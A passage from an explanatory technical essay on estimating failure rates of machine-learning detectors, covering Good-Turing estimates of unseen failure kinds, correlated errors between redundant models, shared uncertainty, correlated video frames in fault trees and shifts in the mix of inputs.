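where n is the number of trials so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, take one trial out of the record and ask whether the rest of the record would have prepared the team for it. If its kind of failure appears nowhere else, it would have been a surprise. If 10 kinds each appeared once in 10,000 trials, 10 of the trials would have been surprises. About 0.1% of future trials should therefore show a kind not yet seen, even after the team has repaired every known kind.

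The benefit of repairs depends on how the failures are spread over kinds. Each of these invented detectors failed 45 times in 10,000 trials.

| Kinds of failure seen | Failure rate now | Expected rate after perfect repair of every known kind |
|---|---|---|
| 3 kinds, seen 20, 15 and 10 times | 0.45% | Near 0 |
| 12 kinds, two seen 20 and 15 times and ten seen once | 0.45% | 0.10% |
| 45 kinds, each seen once | 0.45% | 0.45% |

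In the last row, 45 perfect repairs make almost no difference, because each removes one very rare kind of error and a great many others remain. Similarly, if the detector's three misses were all of different kinds, its expected miss rate after repair is still 3 in 10,000. The team had presented that figure as a 95% upper bound, but under this assumption it is only the average.

The estimate depends on which failures count as the same kind. An engineer who describes every miss in enough detail will find each one unique, and no repair will seem to help. If she labels them all "poor visibility", no miss counts as a new kind, and one repair seems to remove them all. For this estimate, two failures should count as the same kind only if one repair would remove both, which the engineer usually has to test. The estimate also assumes that the mix of inputs stays the same and that repairs create no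 new failures.

Software engineers have a related bound based on the number of faults. According to SaRS, the Safety and Reliability Society, software that begins with N faults should run for an average of at least eT/N between failures after a period of use T, where e is about 2.718. This assumes that engineers correctly diagnose and repair every fault that causes a failure. By then, common faults will have caused failures and been repaired, and very rare ones add little to the failure rate. Faults that would cause a failure about once in time T contribute the most, each adding 1/(eT) to the expected failure rate. With 100 initial faults and 10,000 trials, the remaining rate is at most 0.37%. This bound is hard to apply to a trained network, which has no obvious number of faults.

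### Two models that fail together

A company can also reduce risk by having a second model check the first. If each model errs on a share p of cases, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then

chance that both err = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

A correlation of 0 means that one model's errors carry no information about the other's, and with equal error rates a correlation of 1 means that both err on exactly the same cases. For two models that each err 1% of the time, the formula gives:

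| Correlation of errors | Both models err | First model's errors that the second avoids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 89% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 40% |

A safety case that assumes independence when the correlation is 0.3 underestimates the risk 31 times over.

A common cause can produce a correlation of this size without any direct link between the models. Suppose 3% of scenes are hard, and each model errs on a third of those, independently of the other, and on no other scenes. Each model then errs on 1% of all scenes. Both err on a ninth of the hard scenes, or 0.33% of all scenes, whereas multiplying their overall error rates would give 0.01%. A team that knew which scenes were hard could calculate the 0.33% figure without measuring any correlation.

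In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call it unrealistic to assume that failures are independent, even for redundant software that engineers have deliberately built in different ways. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were not independent either, with an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

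*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compared 15 small models on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. The average correlation over the 105 pairs of models was 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 with methods that limit the influence of extreme cases. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families, so using a second model from a different company may not help much. Errors in the answer key were not the main explanation, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the models' average errors by only about 5%.

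These correlations describe the size and direction of numerical errors, so they can't be used directly in the formula above, which is for answers that are either right or wrong. Studies of right-or-wrong answers also find many shared errors. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four language models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. If the models had made errors independently and at the same rate, each would have had to get about half the questions wrong to produce that many shared errors.

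For questions with several possible wrong answers, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separately measures how often two models are both wrong when at least one is, and how often they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The second measure matters for a system that compares the models' answers, because it can raise an alarm only when the answers differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one collection of results and 60% on another, at least about double its baselines. This rate was higher for more accurate models. A company that replaces both models with more accurate ones may therefore have fewer errors but catch a smaller share of those that remain.

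### When the uncertainty itself is shared

Failures can also be statistically dependent because the same gap in knowledge applies to every component. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen analysed this in *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), where they argue that whether an uncertainty counts as chance or as lack of knowledge depends on the model an engineer chooses. The choice matters because an analysis that treats a shared lack of knowledge as separate chance in each component ignores this dependence and can misjudge the whole system's risk.

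For example, suppose a new type of detector fails on either 0.1% or 1.9% of cases, and both values are equally likely, so the average is 1%. If a car carries two detectors of this type, either both have the low rate or both have the high one. Averaging over those two possibilities gives a 0.018% chance that both fail, even if they fail independently once the rate is known. This is nearly twice the 0.01% chance given by multiplying the averages.

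When a single error is enough to cause failure, wrongly assuming that errors are independent has the opposite effect and overstates the risk. Suppose a delivery robot has to get 100 detections right in a row. If each detection independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the robot fails on 63% of its trips. If the error rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, and is the same for every detection, the average chance of a failed trip is 47%.

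### Video frames in a fault tree

A detector on a vehicle sees the same object in many frames. If glare makes it miss a sign in one frame, it will probably miss the sign in the next, so the frames are not independent trials. Suppose a company tests a detector on 10,000 frames from 500 short clips and finds no errors. If the detector would get either all the frames in a clip right or all of them wrong, the company has run only 500 independent trials, and the upper bound on the detector's error rate is 60 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that in the worst case, ignoring even a slight correlation between failures can lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

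The 2025 study of the runway-sign detector by Pai has to deal with the same difficulty. The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a no-entry sign. A fault tree allots the learned component 2 failures to confirm a sign per 10,000 taxi operations. The component looks at 12 images and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If m is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent,

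chance of failure = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)^(12 − i), summed over i = 7 to 12

A miss rate of 12.4% per image would use up the whole budget. Pai sets the limit at 10%, which gives a calculated failure rate of 0.5 in 10,000. He also calculates that a test would need about 26,400 independent images to estimate the miss rate closely enough.

A network can meet the 10% limit and still exceed the budget. Suppose low sun shines into the camera on 5% of approaches and raises the miss rate on those approaches to 60%, while the rate on the others is 7.4%. The average is still 10%, but the component fails on two thirds of the approaches into the sun, or about 333 in 10,000 approaches overall. This is more than 160 times the budget.

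Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. He says he uses the formula only to set requirements, and that engineers must check the finished component on real sequences of images. This defence is reasonable if they measure the failure rate for whole approaches, because they would not discover the problem with the sun by measuring only the 10% rate per image.

Khlaaf's objection to random-failure measures also covers fault trees. If an accident requires several failures at once, the tree usually multiplies their probabilities, and the result can be far too low when the failures share a cause. But if any one of several failures is enough to cause an accident, the tree adds their probabilities, and the sum can't be lower than the true probability, whatever the causes.

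### When the mix of inputs changes

The earlier miss rates for summer and winter were weighted averages:

overall rate = t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + t₃q₃ + …

Here t is the share of inputs of one kind and q is the error rate on that kind. This version of the example adds rain and a test set with equal shares of each kind.

| | Miss rate | Share of test set | Share in summer | Share in winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
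| Clear daylight | 0.5% | 33.3% | 85% | 55% |
| Rain | 2% | 33.3% | 10% | 20% |
| Dusk | 10% | 33.3% | 5% | 25% |
| Overall miss rate | | 4.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

The test set overestimates the miss rate in both seasons because it contains so many dusk scenes. Salako and colleagues point out that a test this hard can support a cautious claim about ordinary use, as long as the error rate on each kind of scene stays the same. The mix of scenes also determines how much a repair lowers the overall miss rate. Halving the misses at dusk would lower the summer rate by 0.25 percentage points and the winter rate by 1.25.

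*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same weighting to classifiers. It combines an operational profile, which describes how often each sort of input will occur in use, with evidence on how easily small changes to an input lead to errors. This gives an estimate of the probability that the classifier gets a random input from real use wrong. Errors on common inputs therefore raise the estimate more than errors on rare ones. The paper compares the estimate with a limit derived from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, using fault trees.

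All such calculations depend on dividing the inputs by a feature that affects the error rate. In the earlier example of people at dusk, the detector missed 30% of those in dark clothing and 12% of those in light clothing, but distance explained the whole difference. It missed 36% of distant people and 6% of near ones, whatever they wore. Suppose the cars move to a road where everyone wears dark clothing and only a fifth of the people are far away. A team that weights by clothing would predict a miss rate of 30%, but the true rate would be 12%. On a road where everyone wears light clothing and four fifths of the people are far away, the team would predict 12%, but the true rate would be 30%. Assuming the wrong cause can therefore lead a team to overestimate or underestimate the risk from the same data.

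### Three estimates from one record

The detector described earlier failed 45 times in 10,000 trials. Of those failures, 35 belong to two groups and ten are one of a kind. The team has tried to fix every failure but has not run new tests. People who hold different views could calculate different upper bounds on the risk.

| Treatment of the record | Failures counted | 95% upper bound per 10,000 |
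|---|---|---|
| Every error had a cause, and the team has removed all of them | 0 | 3 |
| All errors count, whatever their causes | 45 | 58 |
| The two groups are gone, but the ten single failures count | 10 | 17 |

The first bound is too low even if every repair worked, because the Good–Turing estimate for new kinds of failure alone is 10 in 10,000. People who look for the cause of every error tend to underestimate risk in this way. They can also overestimate it by treating a known fault as urgent when the conditions that trigger it almost never occur.

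If the repairs worked, the second bound is several times too high, and the company might reject a good detector or pay for safeguards it doesn't need. People who only count errors also tend to underestimate risk when they multiply the error rates of models that share a weakness, or apply a summer error rate to winter.

The third bound is the most realistic if the team diagnosed both groups correctly. If the team mistook a shared feature for the cause, all 35 failures may remain, and the true rate could be 45 in 10,000. Looking for groups can also produce overestimates if nobody checks the groups' error rates on new data.

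A fairly small number of new tests can reveal the largest of these mistakes. In 3,000 new trials, the detector should fail about 13 or 14 times if the repairs did nothing, and about three times if they removed every known kind of failure.
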